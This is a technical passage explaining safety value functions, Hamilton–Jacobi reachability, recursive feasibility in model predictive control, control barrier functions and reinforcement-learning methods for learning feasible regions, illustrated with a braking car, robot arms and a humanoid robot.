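An action that is safe according to Qₕ keeps the system safe only if the controller also chooses well afterwards. Suppose a car 23 metres away at 20 metres per second brakes fully for one step, then follows the policy that coasts until 18 metres. After the first step, the car is 21 metres away at 19 metres per second. It coasts for two more steps, to 17.2 metres, and then needs 19 metres to stop. The first action was the safest one available, but the car still overshoots by 1.8 metres. To judge an action under a particular policy, we have to replace Vₕ(s′) in the definition of Qₕ with that policy's safety value at s′.

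### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is the continuous-time version of the same theory. To see the connection, subtract Vₕ(s) from both sides of the safety Bellman equation:

0 = max{h(s) − Vₕ(s), min over a of [Vₕ(s′) − Vₕ(s)]}

The second term is the change in the value over one step. We can divide it by the length of the step without affecting whether the maximum is 0. As the step gets shorter, the term becomes the rate at which the value changes as the system moves:

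0 = max{h(s) − Vₕ(s), min over a of ∇Vₕ(s)·f(s, a)}

Here ∇Vₕ lists the slope of the value along each state variable, and f(s, a) is now the rate of change of the state. Under this equation, either the present is the worst moment and Vₕ equals h, or the worst is still to come and the best action keeps Vₕ constant. For a car modelled in continuous time, the solution is v²/20 − d. Full braking keeps this value constant, and coasting raises it by v metres every second.

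The value function often has kinks, where its slope is undefined. Mathematicians therefore use a broader notion of a solution, called a *viscosity solution*, which still applies at these points.

To account for disturbances such as wind, the theory uses the same kind of game as Bertsekas and Rhodes did, with an opponent who now tries to raise the value. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), explains that a real disturbance does not react to the controller, but that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the chosen action.

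The method comes from the mathematics of pursuit, in which one player tries to catch another. Lygeros (2002), in *On the relation of reachability to minimum cost optimal control*, connected reachable and invariant sets with control problems that optimize the minimum of a function of the state over a period of time. Reversing the function's sign turns this minimum into the maximum used here. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the sign of the solution to a Hamilton–Jacobi equation identifies the states from which an opponent can force the system into a target set within a given time. If the target set contains the collisions, these are the states to avoid.

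The proof by Mitchell and his coauthors had to account for collisions that happen before the final time. If only the final position counted, an aircraft could fly straight through the other one and still be counted as safe, as long as it came out the far side before time ran out. They therefore let the opponent freeze the motion at any moment, so that even a brief collision counts. Taking the maximum of h over time has the same effect. For two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, the resulting danger zone extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but not far behind it, because an aircraft always moves forward.

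*Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (2009) contrasts this indirect route, through a value function, with viability theory, which computes the sets directly. One advantage of the indirect route is accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues note that viability methods locate the boundary only to the nearest grid point, whereas a continuous value function allows interpolation. Suppose a grid has points at 20 and 22 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. A method that only classifies points as inside or outside the set can place the boundary only somewhere between the two. The safety values there are 1 and −1, so interpolation puts the boundary at 21 metres, which is exactly right.

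### Why grids stop at about six variables

The standard solver Derajić describes stores a value, initially h, at every point of a grid over the states. In each round, it estimates the slopes at each point from the values at neighbouring points and finds the best action and the worst disturbance there. It then updates the value, raising it to h if it has fallen below h. The solver repeats this until the values stop changing by more than a small tolerance.

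This grid grows with the number of variables, as the deletion method's does. At 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion points, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 8 terabytes. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that halving the grid spacing makes a three-variable problem take at least eight times as long.

In 2005, researchers using grid methods could study systems with up to three variables interactively, while four or five variables were slow but possible. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), puts the practical limit at six. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes grid methods as accurate for systems that typically have fewer than six variables and intractable for larger ones, and Derajić gives a limit of roughly five or six. The limit has therefore risen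 by about one variable in two decades of better computers. This is expected, because at 100 grid points per variable, a computer with a hundred times the speed and memory can handle only one more variable.

Some systems avoid the limit because they can be split into smaller, overlapping parts. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that combines the results from these parts, which made it possible to analyse a quadrotor drone with ten state variables. For systems with up to 13 variables, Derajić replaces the grid with a search over extreme control inputs and trains a network on the results. The network's output is only a candidate safe set and lacks the grid method's guarantee.

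A grid solution also applies only to the obstacles in the original problem. A robot that discovers a new obstacle would in principle have to recompute the solution, and Derajić reports that this computation takes seconds to minutes even for small problems.

### Two other functions with the same zero set

Other functions can describe the same region. The *cost value function* is the discounted sum of costs from the constrained Markov decision process, calculated for a single starting state. The cost c(s) is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, so the function is 0 only if the system never violates the constraint. Its Bellman equation is the ordinary one with costs in place of rewards, F(s) = c(s) + γF(s′), where F is the cost value function. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026)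 develops a continuous-time formulation that also accumulates a running cost, and proves that its value function is the only bounded viscosity solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

The *constraint decay function* is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. It is 1 if the system violates the constraint now, and it shrinks as the first violation moves further into the future. If there is never a violation, N is infinite and the function is 0. Its equation is

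F(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s))γF(s′)

The factor 1 − c(s) stops the count at the first violation, so the constraint decay function equals the cost value function in a version of the problem where every run ends at that point.

The minimum of each function over policies is 0 throughout the feasible region and positive outside it. The table compares these minimums with the safety value for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with γ = 0.9. In this simulation, a car that passes the face of the obstacle stays past it, so every later step counts as a violation.

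| Distance (metres) | Safety value | Cost value function | Constraint decay function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20.95 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.35 |

Safe states are those where a controller can still prevent a violation. Among these states, the safety value distinguishes a car with 4 metres to spare from one with none. Mitchell and colleagues objected to an older function, the minimum time to reach the unsafe set, because it is constant over all the safe states.

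Outside the feasible region, the three functions measure different things. Suppose two systems first violate their constraints on the tenth step, but one recovers immediately and the other never does. The constraint decay function is 0.35 for both, while the cost value function is 0.35 for the first and 3.5 for the second. The safety value depends only on how severe the worst violation is, however long it lasts. These differences affect which action looks best once a violation is unavoidable.

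In the table, the safety value passes smoothly through 0 at the boundary, while the other two functions jump. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the minimum time to reach a set often jumps at the boundary, which makes it hard to compute accurately there. For the balanced pole, however, the safety value jumps from −1 to infinity at a lean of 1, while the constraint decay function changes gradually. From a lean of 1.001, the first violation comes after 10 steps and the constraint decay function is 0.35. From 1.000001, the violation comes after 20 steps and the function is 0.12. So the function that is easiest to approximate near the boundary depends on the system.

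The safety value needs a graded measurement, such as a distance, to provide a margin, while the other two functions need only a signal that a violation has occurred, which a bump sensor can supply. Yang and colleagues consider the safety value better for describing a feasible region accurately when h is continuous, because it uses the extra information.

The cost value and constraint decay functions are easier to solve for. With a fixed policy and a finite number of states, their equations are linear, and Yang and colleagues give an exact solution for each. Both equations already include a discount, so each has only one solution, which a computer can find from any starting estimate. Yang and colleagues also show that the choice of function doesn't change the feasible region or the best policy inside it.

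That result assumes exact values, but a learned function has errors. With γ = 0.9, a first violation 100 steps away gives a constraint decay function of only 0.00003, which even a small error could make indistinguishable from 0. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the value to 0.37. A designer who uses either discounted function therefore has to consider the longest possible delay before a violation when choosing γ.

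## Why can a controller that meets its constraints now run out of safe actions later?

A controller that has the exact safety value function needs to look only one step ahead, because the value already accounts for every later step. Most controllers do not have this function and cannot check infinitely many steps, so they solve a substitute problem that constrains only a limited number of steps. Because the constraint does not cover later steps, every plan can meet it and the controller can still reach a state where no acceptable plan exists.

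### Planning a few steps at a time

At each step, a model predictive controller searches for the sequence of N actions that minimizes its objective function while meeting the constraints, then carries out only the first action. The number N is called the *horizon*.

Suppose the braking car's planner minimises braking subject to h ≤ 0 for the next two steps. The car is 4 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. If it coasts, it covers 2 metres in each step and ends exactly at the obstacle, where h = 0. This plan meets the constraint and requires no braking, so the car coasts. One step later it is 2 metres away, and the next two steps will cover at least 3.9 metres even with full braking, so the planning problem has no solution. The crash became unavoidable much earlier, when the distance fell below 21 metres, but the planner could still meet the constraint because it covered only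 two steps.

Yang and colleagues distinguish the "virtual time" in which the plan runs from the "real time" in which the car moves. The task fixes the real-time constraint, which never ends. The designer chooses the virtual-time constraint, which only has to be at least as strict as the real-time constraint at the current step.

Control theorists call a planning problem *recursively feasible* if having a solution at the first step guarantees a solution at every later one. A long enough horizon can ensure this. For the car at 20 metres per second, checking 21 steps is enough, because the car can stop within 20 steps of its first action. For most systems, nobody knows the required length. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, note that one general guarantee of this kind typically needs a very long horizon.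 Their method gives the last part of the plan extra weight in the objective, which pushes the plan towards a region around the target where the controller is known to work. A larger weight extends the guarantee to more starting states, but the method is meant for systems that should settle at a target.

### Where the plan has to end

The other standard way is to require the plan to end in a *terminal set*, a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. After the controller carries out the first action of such a plan, the remaining N − 1 actions still lead into the terminal set, and from there some action keeps the state in the set. Adding that action gives a new N-step plan, so the next planning problem also has a solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. Derajić points out that this assumes that the prediction model matches the real system and its sensors.

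The simplest terminal set consists of states in which the system stands still. A car that can slow by 1 metre per second in each step needs 20 steps to stop from 20 metres per second, so a planner with this terminal set and a horizon of 10 steps would find no solution, even on a clear road a kilometre long. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) recommends a large terminal set because a small one shrinks the set of states from which the controller can start. If the terminal set is the whole feasible region, the planner has a solution from every feasible state.

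*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) reports 400 simulated runs of each controller on a robot arm that had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground. With no terminal constraint and a horizon of 15 steps (75 milliseconds), almost 70 per cent of the runs ended in a collision or hit a joint limit. The controller that had to end every plan at a standstill never failed. However, in tests with a horizon of 45 steps, its cost was more than 30 per cent above the optimum, compared with 15 to 18 per cent for controllers that used a learned safe set.

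A neural network estimates the highest joint speed from which the arm can still stop, and a safety margin lowers this estimate. Even if every state in the resulting set is safe, the set may not be controlled invariant. As with the set of cars at least 30 metres away, there may be states in it from which every available action leads out of the set. Lunardi and his coauthors therefore allow the arm to leave the set if it can return within a limited number of steps, and they add an emergency plan that stops the arm. Their best controller failed in under 2 per cent of runs when the margin was above 30 per cent.

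An earlier version of the method appeared in Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*. In its tests, 31 of 100 runs failed without a terminal constraint, 31 failed with one that the planner could violate at a heavy penalty, and 5 failed with the receding-constraint method. The paper's proof of recursive feasibility contained a mistake, which Lunardi and colleagues corrected in 2026. The original proof let each state in the set take a different number of steps to return to it. Since the planned trajectory changes at every step, the controller could keep switching to states that need longer and postpone the return indefinitely. The corrected proof requires a single number of steps that works for every state in the set.

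### Initially and endlessly feasible states

Yang and colleagues call a state *initially feasible* if the planning problem has a solution there. The state is *endlessly feasible* if the problem also has a solution at every later step, whichever solution the controller applies each time. The second definition covers all solutions because the choice between them depends on the objective. A controller with only a two-step constraint may avoid a crash if its objective favours hard braking, but it crashes if the objective favours coasting.

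Both terms also apply to policies. A policy is initially feasible in a state if it satisfies the virtual-time constraint from there, and endlessly feasible if it also satisfies the constraint from every state it later reaches. A half-trained policy can fail either test in a state where a better policy would pass. A controller may therefore run out of safe actions because the constraint is badly designed or because the policy is not yet good enough.

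The table gives the distances at which a car travelling at 20 metres per second is feasible in each sense when the planner requires h ≤ 0 for a fixed number of steps.

| Steps checked | Initially feasible from | Endlessly feasible from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 metres | no distance |
| 5 | 9 metres | no distance |
| 10 | 15.5 metres | no distance |
| 21 | 21 metres | 21 metres |

With a ten-step horizon, a car 22 metres away has a solution that begins with coasting. After coasting for one step, the car is 20 metres away. The planner still finds solutions there, but no policy can prevent the crash. A car that starts further back can coast to the same point.

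A constraint with too little lookahead makes the initially feasible region too large and the endlessly feasible region too small. Yang and his coauthors prove this for every virtual-time constraint weaker than the real one. A weaker constraint allows every solution that a stronger one allows, and more. The extra solutions make more states look acceptable now, but any of these solutions may lead to a state with no solution later.

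Making a constraint stricter than the real one can enlarge the endlessly feasible region, because it removes dangerous solutions, or shrink it, because it rejects some safe states at the outset.

For any virtual-time constraint, the endlessly feasible region lies inside the initially feasible region, which lies inside the constraint set. The states in which the optimal policy is endlessly feasible include the constraint's whole endlessly feasible region and, as with any policy, lie inside Ω*. If the constraint's initially and endlessly feasible regions are the same, the optimal policy is endlessly feasible in exactly that set.

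The paper's design rule is therefore to choose a constraint whose initially feasible and endlessly feasible regions both equal Ω*. It is then enough to check whether the current problem has a solution, whereas finding the endlessly feasible region directly would mean checking every solution at every future step.

Requiring h ≤ 0 at every future step satisfies the rule. So does a one-step constraint that requires the current state to meet the real constraint and the next state to lie in Ω*. A short horizon is harmless if the system can be kept safe indefinitely from every state in the set required at its end. When Ω* is unknown, the designer can use a smaller controlled invariant set. The two regions still coincide, but they leave out some feasible states.

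### Control barrier functions and the safety index

A *control barrier function* B describes such a set and also limits how quickly the system may approach its edge. It must be positive wherever h is positive, so that B ≤ 0 guarantees that the state meets the constraint. In addition, every state must have an action that satisfies

B(s′) − B(s) ≤ −α(B(s))

where α is an increasing function whose output is never larger in size than its input. The usual choice is a fixed fraction of B. If we also write α for that fraction, the condition becomes

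B(s′) ≤ (1 − α)B(s)

With α = 0.1, a state with B = −10 may be followed by one with B = −9, but not by one closer to zero. The margin can shrink by at most a tenth of its current value in each step, so it never reaches zero. Outside the set, where B is positive, B must fall by at least a tenth of its current value in each step, which brings the system back towards safety.

For the car, B = h = −d fails the second requirement. A car 15 metres away at 20 metres per second will be 13 metres away after one step whatever it does, but the condition with α = 0.1 requires a distance of at least 13.5 metres. B therefore has to depend on speed as well as distance.

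The *safety index*, which Liu and Tomizuka introduced in 2014, includes it by design. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this form for avoiding collisions:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

Here d_min is the smallest distance allowed and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is −v for the car. The designer chooses σ, n and k, all positive. The one-step condition is

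φ(s′) ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0}

If φ is positive, it must fall by at least η in each step until it reaches zero. If φ is zero or less, it only has to stay at or below zero, so the safety index does not limit how fast the system approaches the edge.

Ma and his coauthors assume that some action always satisfies this condition. Whether one does depends on the parameters. For the car with d_min = 0, moving forward raises φ at a rate of n·dⁿ⁻¹·v, and full braking lowers it at a rate of 10k. In continuous time, the car can therefore stay in the set only if

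n·dⁿ⁻¹·v ≤ 10k

everywhere on the edge. A design rule that Yang and colleagues take from earlier work applies this test at the car's top speed.

### The braking experiment

Yang and colleagues tested these constraints on the braking car. The controller had to avoid the obstacle while minimizing the square of the deceleration. They applied the same constraints to a model predictive controller with a ten-step horizon and to a reinforcement learning policy, then ran the car from each starting state to see whether the planning problem stayed solvable.

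The first constraint required h ≤ 0 for a fixed number of steps. When the model predictive controller checked only two steps, some cars that had started inside Ω* crashed. As the number of steps increased, the initially feasible region shrank and the set of states from which the controller stayed safe grew. At ten steps, both nearly matched Ω*.

A ten-step planning horizon is not long enough at every speed. A car needs ten steps to stop from 10 metres per second and twenty from 20. If the car is 21 metres from an obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second, it can coast for an entire ten-step plan and still have a metre left. The planner therefore lets it coast, and after one step no policy can prevent the crash.

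The second constraint used a barrier, B = −d + kv², and the third used a safety index with σ = 0.12. For each setting, the table shows how much room the car needs to count as safe at two speeds.

| Function | At 10 metres per second | At 20 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stopping distance | 5.5 metres | 21 metres |
| Barrier, k = 0.5 | 50 metres | 200 metres |
| Barrier, k = 0.05 | 5 metres | 20 metres |
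| Safety index, n = 2, k = 5 | 7.1 metres | 10 metres |
| Safety index, n = 0.5, k = 0.23 | 5.9 metres | 22.3 metres |

With k = 0.5, the barrier is far too cautious. It excludes most of the feasible region, and cars that start in the remaining part brake immediately. With k = 0.05, the barrier is the textbook formula for stopping distance, and Yang and his coauthors found that its region matched Ω*. In the simulation, the initially and endlessly feasible regions coincided for both values of k.

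The match at k = 0.05 is not quite exact because the simulated car moves in steps. Full braking raises B by 0.05 in each step while the car is moving at 1 metre per second or more. With α = 0.1, which the paper uses, the condition allows this increase only if the car has at least half a metre to spare. Closer to the edge, no action satisfies the condition. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose α by trial, without checking that a suitable action always exists. A margin based on the exact stopping distance would avoid the problem, because full braking leaves it unchanged.

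The safety index with n = 2 and k = 5 defines a set that is not invariant. A car 7.1 metres away at 10 metres per second is just inside the set. After one step of full braking, the car is 6.1 metres away at 9 metres per second, and φ has risen from −0.3 to 7.9. No action could have kept the car in the set, so the planning problem has no solution, even though the car can still stop with 1.6 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second the error is dangerous, because the set includes a car 10.1 metres away that needs 21 metres to stop. With n = 0.5 and k = 0.23, the required distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, as the real stopping distance does, and the set is close to Ω*.

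The fourth constraint required the safety value of the policy that always brakes fully to be at most 0 now and at the next step. Both of its regions equalled Ω*, as the theory predicts.

The learned policies began with small feasible regions. After 10 training iterations under the ten-step constraint, cars that started at high speed crashed. In some states the policy met the constraint for all ten steps and violated it afterwards. The regions then grew steadily, and by iteration 10,000 they were close to those of the model predictive controller. The regions also grew under the other constraints, but the early stages differed. With the safety index or the safety value, the initially feasible region was at first much larger than the endlessly feasible region, because even a poor policy can often stay inside a set for one more step. With the barrier, the two regions were nearly the same throughout,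 because a policy that approaches the edge too fast fails the barrier condition immediately.

A state that fails a substitute constraint does not always lead to a crash. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues steered a simulated unicycle around a circular obstacle, using a barrier that was stricter than the real constraint. Some runs began in states that the barrier excluded and still avoided the obstacle.

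### Why a barrier brakes earlier on the same set

A barrier function and a safety value function can describe the same safe set and still make the car drive differently. The car's optimal safety value Vₕ is also a valid barrier function. A constraint on the value requires Vₕ(s′) ≤ 0, whereas the barrier condition requires Vₕ(s′) ≤ (1 − α)Vₕ(s).

A car 30 metres away at 20 metres per second has Vₕ = 21 − 30 = −9. Coasting for one step raises the value to −7, which the value constraint allows. With α = 0.1, the barrier condition allows an increase only to −8.1, so the car must brake with at least 55 per cent of full strength.

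Under the value constraint, the car can coast until the distance falls below 23 metres. With α = 0.1, the barrier condition lets each step use only a tenth of the margin. A step of coasting uses 2 metres, so the car needs a margin of at least 20 metres to coast, and it must brake below 41 metres. With α = 0.5, it must brake below 25 metres. With α = 1, the barrier condition is identical to the value constraint.

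Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) tune this fraction in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*. For linear systems, they turn any convex controlled invariant set with the origin in its interior into a barrier by measuring how much the set must be scaled to put the state on its edge. For the balanced pole, whose feasible region runs from −1 to 1, this gives B = |x| − 1. At a lean of 0.9, a correction of 0.8 is enough to keep the pole in the region, but with α = 0.1 the barrier requires at least 0.89. They recommend a small fraction when measurements are noisy or the motors respond slowly, and a fraction near 1 when the controller should follow its original task as closely as possible.

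Braking or turning early need not take more effort overall. In *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020) simulated a point robot that had to pass an obstacle of radius 1.5. With a barrier constraint (α = 0.1) and a five-step horizon, the robot turned early and kept a minimum distance of 1.48. With a plain distance constraint, the planning problem was infeasible at the same horizon. Extending the horizon to 30 steps made the plain constraint work, but the robot still turned late and touched the edge of the obstacle. It also used about 12 per cent more control effort than with the barrier constraint, and each plan took more than twice as long to compute.

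Zeng and colleagues warn, however, that if α is too small, the robot may have no action that slows its approach enough, and the planning problem then has no solution even though the robot could still avoid the obstacle. They also note that a value of α that works in one state may fail in a later one, so adding a barrier condition does not by itself make a planner recursively feasible.

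## How can the feasible region be learned from experience?

Grid methods are impractical beyond about six variables, and they need equations for the dynamics. A reinforcement learner needs neither a grid nor equations. It stores its estimate of the safety value function in a neural network and corrects it using *transitions*, which each record a state, an action, the value of h and the next state. The safety Bellman equation links the values of successive states, but corrections based on its original form leave some errors in place permanently.

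### Errors that never fade

Suppose two estimates of an ordinary value function differ by at most 10. If γ = 0.9, updating both once brings them within 9 of each other, because the update multiplies the next state's value by γ. An update that always shrinks the largest difference by a fixed factor is a *contraction*. Repeating it leads every starting estimate to the same answer.

The safety Bellman equation, Vₕ(s) = max{h(s), min over a of Vₕ(s′)}, has no discount factor. For the car standing 4 metres from the obstacle, the true value is −4, but any higher number also satisfies the equation. An update therefore corrects a guess of −7 but leaves a guess of 3 unchanged. A neural network makes errors in both directions throughout training, and these updates would not remove the overestimates.

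Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, wanted to apply reachability analysis beyond the small problems that its existing tools could handle. They introduced a discounted equation that does contract:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and only the present h counts. For the standing car with γ = 0.9, a guess of 3 falls to 2.3, then 1.67, and on towards −4, because each update removes a tenth of the remaining error.

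This equation is still in use. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves the contraction property for a version that assigns values to actions, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which an opponent picks the worst disturbance.

### A critic and a backup actor

A common way to train on this equation uses two networks. The *critic* estimates the safety Q-function. The *backup actor* represents the backup policy, which pursues safety alone. When actions are continuous, the program cannot compare them all to find the minimum in the equation, so it uses the backup actor's choice instead. For each transition it computes a target

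y = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), Q(s′, b(s′))}

where b(s′) is the backup actor's action in the next state. It moves the critic's estimate for (s, a) a small part of the way towards y, then adjusts the backup actor towards actions that the critic rates as safer.

Suppose a car is 22 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and brakes fully. The critic's estimate is −2 for this action and −0.5 for the backup action in the next state. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.01 × (−22) + 0.99 × (−0.5) = −0.715. If the program moves the first estimate a tenth of the way to the target, it rises from −2 to −1.87, which is closer to the true value of −1.

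Early in training, the backup actor crashes where a better policy would not, so feasible states look infeasible. The discount has the opposite effect.

### How far the discount moves the boundary

The right-hand side of the discounted equation is never larger than that of the original one, so the discounted value is never above the true value. Any error from the discount therefore makes a state look safer than it is.

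Suppose that h = −1 until an unavoidable violation at step T, and h = 1 from then on. The true safety value is 1, however large T is. The discounted value is 1 at the violation, 2γ − 1 one step earlier and 2γ² − 1 two steps earlier. At the start it is

2γᵀ − 1

With γ = 0.99, this is negative whenever the violation is 69 or more steps away, so the learner classifies the state as feasible even though no policy can avoid the violation. The threshold is 7 steps with γ = 0.9 and 693 with γ = 0.999.

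The same thing happens to the braking car. At 20 metres per second it needs 21 metres to stop, but the exact solution of the discounted equation puts the boundary at 10.9 metres with γ = 0.9, 19.5 metres with γ = 0.99 and 20.8 metres with γ = 0.999. Even a learner that solved the equation perfectly with γ = 0.99 would accept a car at 19.6 metres, although the car would overshoot by 1.4 metres. The discounted equation gives a set that contains every feasible state and some infeasible ones, as the deletion method does when it stops early.

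The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, but this slows learning because errors then shrink more slowly. An error takes 69 updates to halve with γ = 0.99 and 693 with γ = 0.999. Chen and colleagues object that a single number therefore controls both the stability of training and the accuracy of the result.

A designer who knows only whether a violation has occurred can also assign violations a larger value of h. If that value is 25 instead of 1, the discounted value becomes 26γᵀ − 1, which stays positive for violations up to 324 steps ahead when γ = 0.99. Because the critic averages over chance outcomes, it also classifies more actions as unsafe. An action now counts as unsafe if it has at least about a 1 in 26 chance of causing a violation at the next step, compared with about 1 in 2 before.

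### Discounts that keep the sign

Discounting does not move the boundary for the cost value function or the constraint decay function, because both are positive in infeasible states and stay positive when multiplied by γ. The table compares them with the discounted safety value for the same example, with γ = 0.99.

| Steps until the violation | Discounted safety value | Cost value function | Constraint decay function |
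|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 69 | −0.0003 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 300 | −0.90 | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | −0.9999 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer allows for the network's errors by counting values below 0.05 as safe, the constraint decay function misses every violation 299 or more steps away. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, therefore expect such small values to cause wrong classifications. In their test on a simulated car, though, a discounted value function did about as well as a network trained directly to predict whether the policy would stay safe.

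El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the constraint function itself. For a controller that acts in discrete steps and must avoid violations, their idea gives

V(s) = max{h(s), γ min over a of V(s′)}

This also contracts, and a violation T steps away now has the value γᵀ, which is always positive. El-Hajj and colleagues prove in continuous time that their equation has a single solution with the correct sign, and their numerical results closely match a standard reachability solver. But over an unlimited horizon the discount shrinks every future h towards 0, so all safe states get the value 0 and the safety margin is lost. The values of distant violations also shrink as quickly as they do in the constraint decay function.

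Another option is to reward safely reaching a given base set instead of counting failures. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that is positive only if the policy can reach that set without first violating a constraint. The discount makes late arrivals count for less but does not change which states have a positive value. This value also shrinks with distance from the base set, but the resulting error is cautious because safe states far from the set look unsafe.

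### Looking many steps ahead

Updates based on single transitions are also slow. If a robot falls 100 steps after a push, the first update that includes the fall changes only the estimate for the state just before the fall. Later updates carry the change back one step at a time, through estimates that may be wrong.

Chen and colleagues let each update cover a random number of steps, n. The parameter λ sets the average n to 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 when λ = 0.99. With probability δⁿ, the target is the maximum of the h values observed over those steps and the critic's estimate for the state where they end. Otherwise, the target is the largest observed h.

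The method separates contraction from accuracy, both of which depended on γ in the discounted equation. The update contracts whenever δ is below 1, and for any such δ the solution approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1. With both parameters at 0.99, each update roughly halves the largest error, whereas the discounted equation with γ = 0.99 removes 1 per cent of it. The solution is still biased at these settings. In the example where h jumps from −1 to 1, it is 2(0.99ᵀ)(1 + 0.01T) − 1, which is negative once T reaches 167 steps, compared with 69 for the discounted equation.

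Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom. They trained a walking policy, then disturbed the robot at the start of each episode and learned the safety value of that fixed policy. The table shows how often each method judged a state safe when the robot went on to violate the constraint. The supervised network learned directly from the outcomes of complete episodes. Chen and colleagues treat this as an ideal that is usually unavailable.

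| Method | Flat ground | Rough ground | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted equation | 49% | 60% | 60% |
| λ = 0.5 | 32% | 45% | 48% |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 6% | 6% |
| Supervised | 0.1% | 3% | 2% |

The baseline raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. Most of its errors probably come from looking only one step ahead, since λ-reachability with λ = 0 also looks one step ahead and did almost as badly. Training lasted only 2,000 updates, and the test does not show how much the one-step methods would have improved with more.

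The gap was smaller on a real robot. Chen and colleagues tested values learned in simulation by pushing the robot and throwing balls at it. With λ = 0.99, the error rate was 20 per cent for pushes and 31 per cent for balls, compared with 45 and 72 per cent for the discounted equation. For pushes, λ = 0.5 did slightly better, at 19 per cent. They suggest that long lookahead depends on a predictable future, which noisy body sensors do not provide. The balls, by contrast, followed smooth paths, and a motion-capture system tracked them.

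### Which failures the learner has to see

The discounted safety value at any state is an average of values of h from that state and later ones, so a critic needs violations in its training data to learn that any state is infeasible. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* notes that such methods need many samples and that networks may forget what they learned earlier. Both problems make it hard to guarantee safety when the number of attempts is limited.

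But the learner needs failures from only part of the state space. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider a controller that has a preferred action for each state and changes it only when necessary, to the nearest action it believes is safe. They define the *critical set* as the unsafe actions in feasible states that are at least as close to the preferred action as the nearest safe action is. They prove that a learned constraint that allows the nearest safe actions produces the right controller exactly when it excludes the whole critical set.

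At 21 metres and 20 metres per second, for example, only full braking is safe. If the controller's preferred action is to brake at 80 per cent of full strength, the nearest safe action is 20 percentage points away, so the critical set runs from 60 per cent up to, but not including, full braking. The learner must identify these actions as unsafe. Wrongly classifying coasting as safe does no harm, because the controller would never choose to coast.

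Massiani and colleagues conclude that the controller can explore by taking its preferred actions within its current constraint. If the constraint wrongly allows a critical action, the controller will eventually try it and learn from the result. They tested this on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable, using a learning algorithm from *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019). After 196 samples and four failures, the controller's actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2 per cent of the action range, although its constraint excluded 43 per cent of the safe state–action pairs. When the preferred actions were random, any unsafe action could be critical, and the learner had to recover almost the whole boundary.

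The saving therefore depends on the task. If the preferred actions change, the critical set changes too, and a constraint that was good enough may no longer be sufficient. Four failures are also acceptable only in a system that can tolerate them. *A Learnable Safety Measure* recommends its method for systems in which failures are costly but not critical.

### Starting states that no policy can save

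Training usually begins from randomly chosen states, some of which may be infeasible. So and colleagues show that, when some are, always training on the worst starting state can fail to make the learner robust. Suppose a car moving at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop and starts either 8 or 12 metres from an obstacle. It crashes from 8 metres under every policy, so a policy that also crashes from 12 metres gets the same worst-case score as one that does not. Training on the worst start will therefore keep using 8 metres, and the learner will never practise from 12 metres, where it could avoid the crash.

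Sampling the starting states uniformly avoids this, but the learner then improves slowly on rare and difficult cases. In an example from So and colleagues, the learner faces chains of states in which a single wrong action ends the run. Its estimate of how to improve is noisier for longer chains, so the longest chain takes the most training if each gets the same number of samples.

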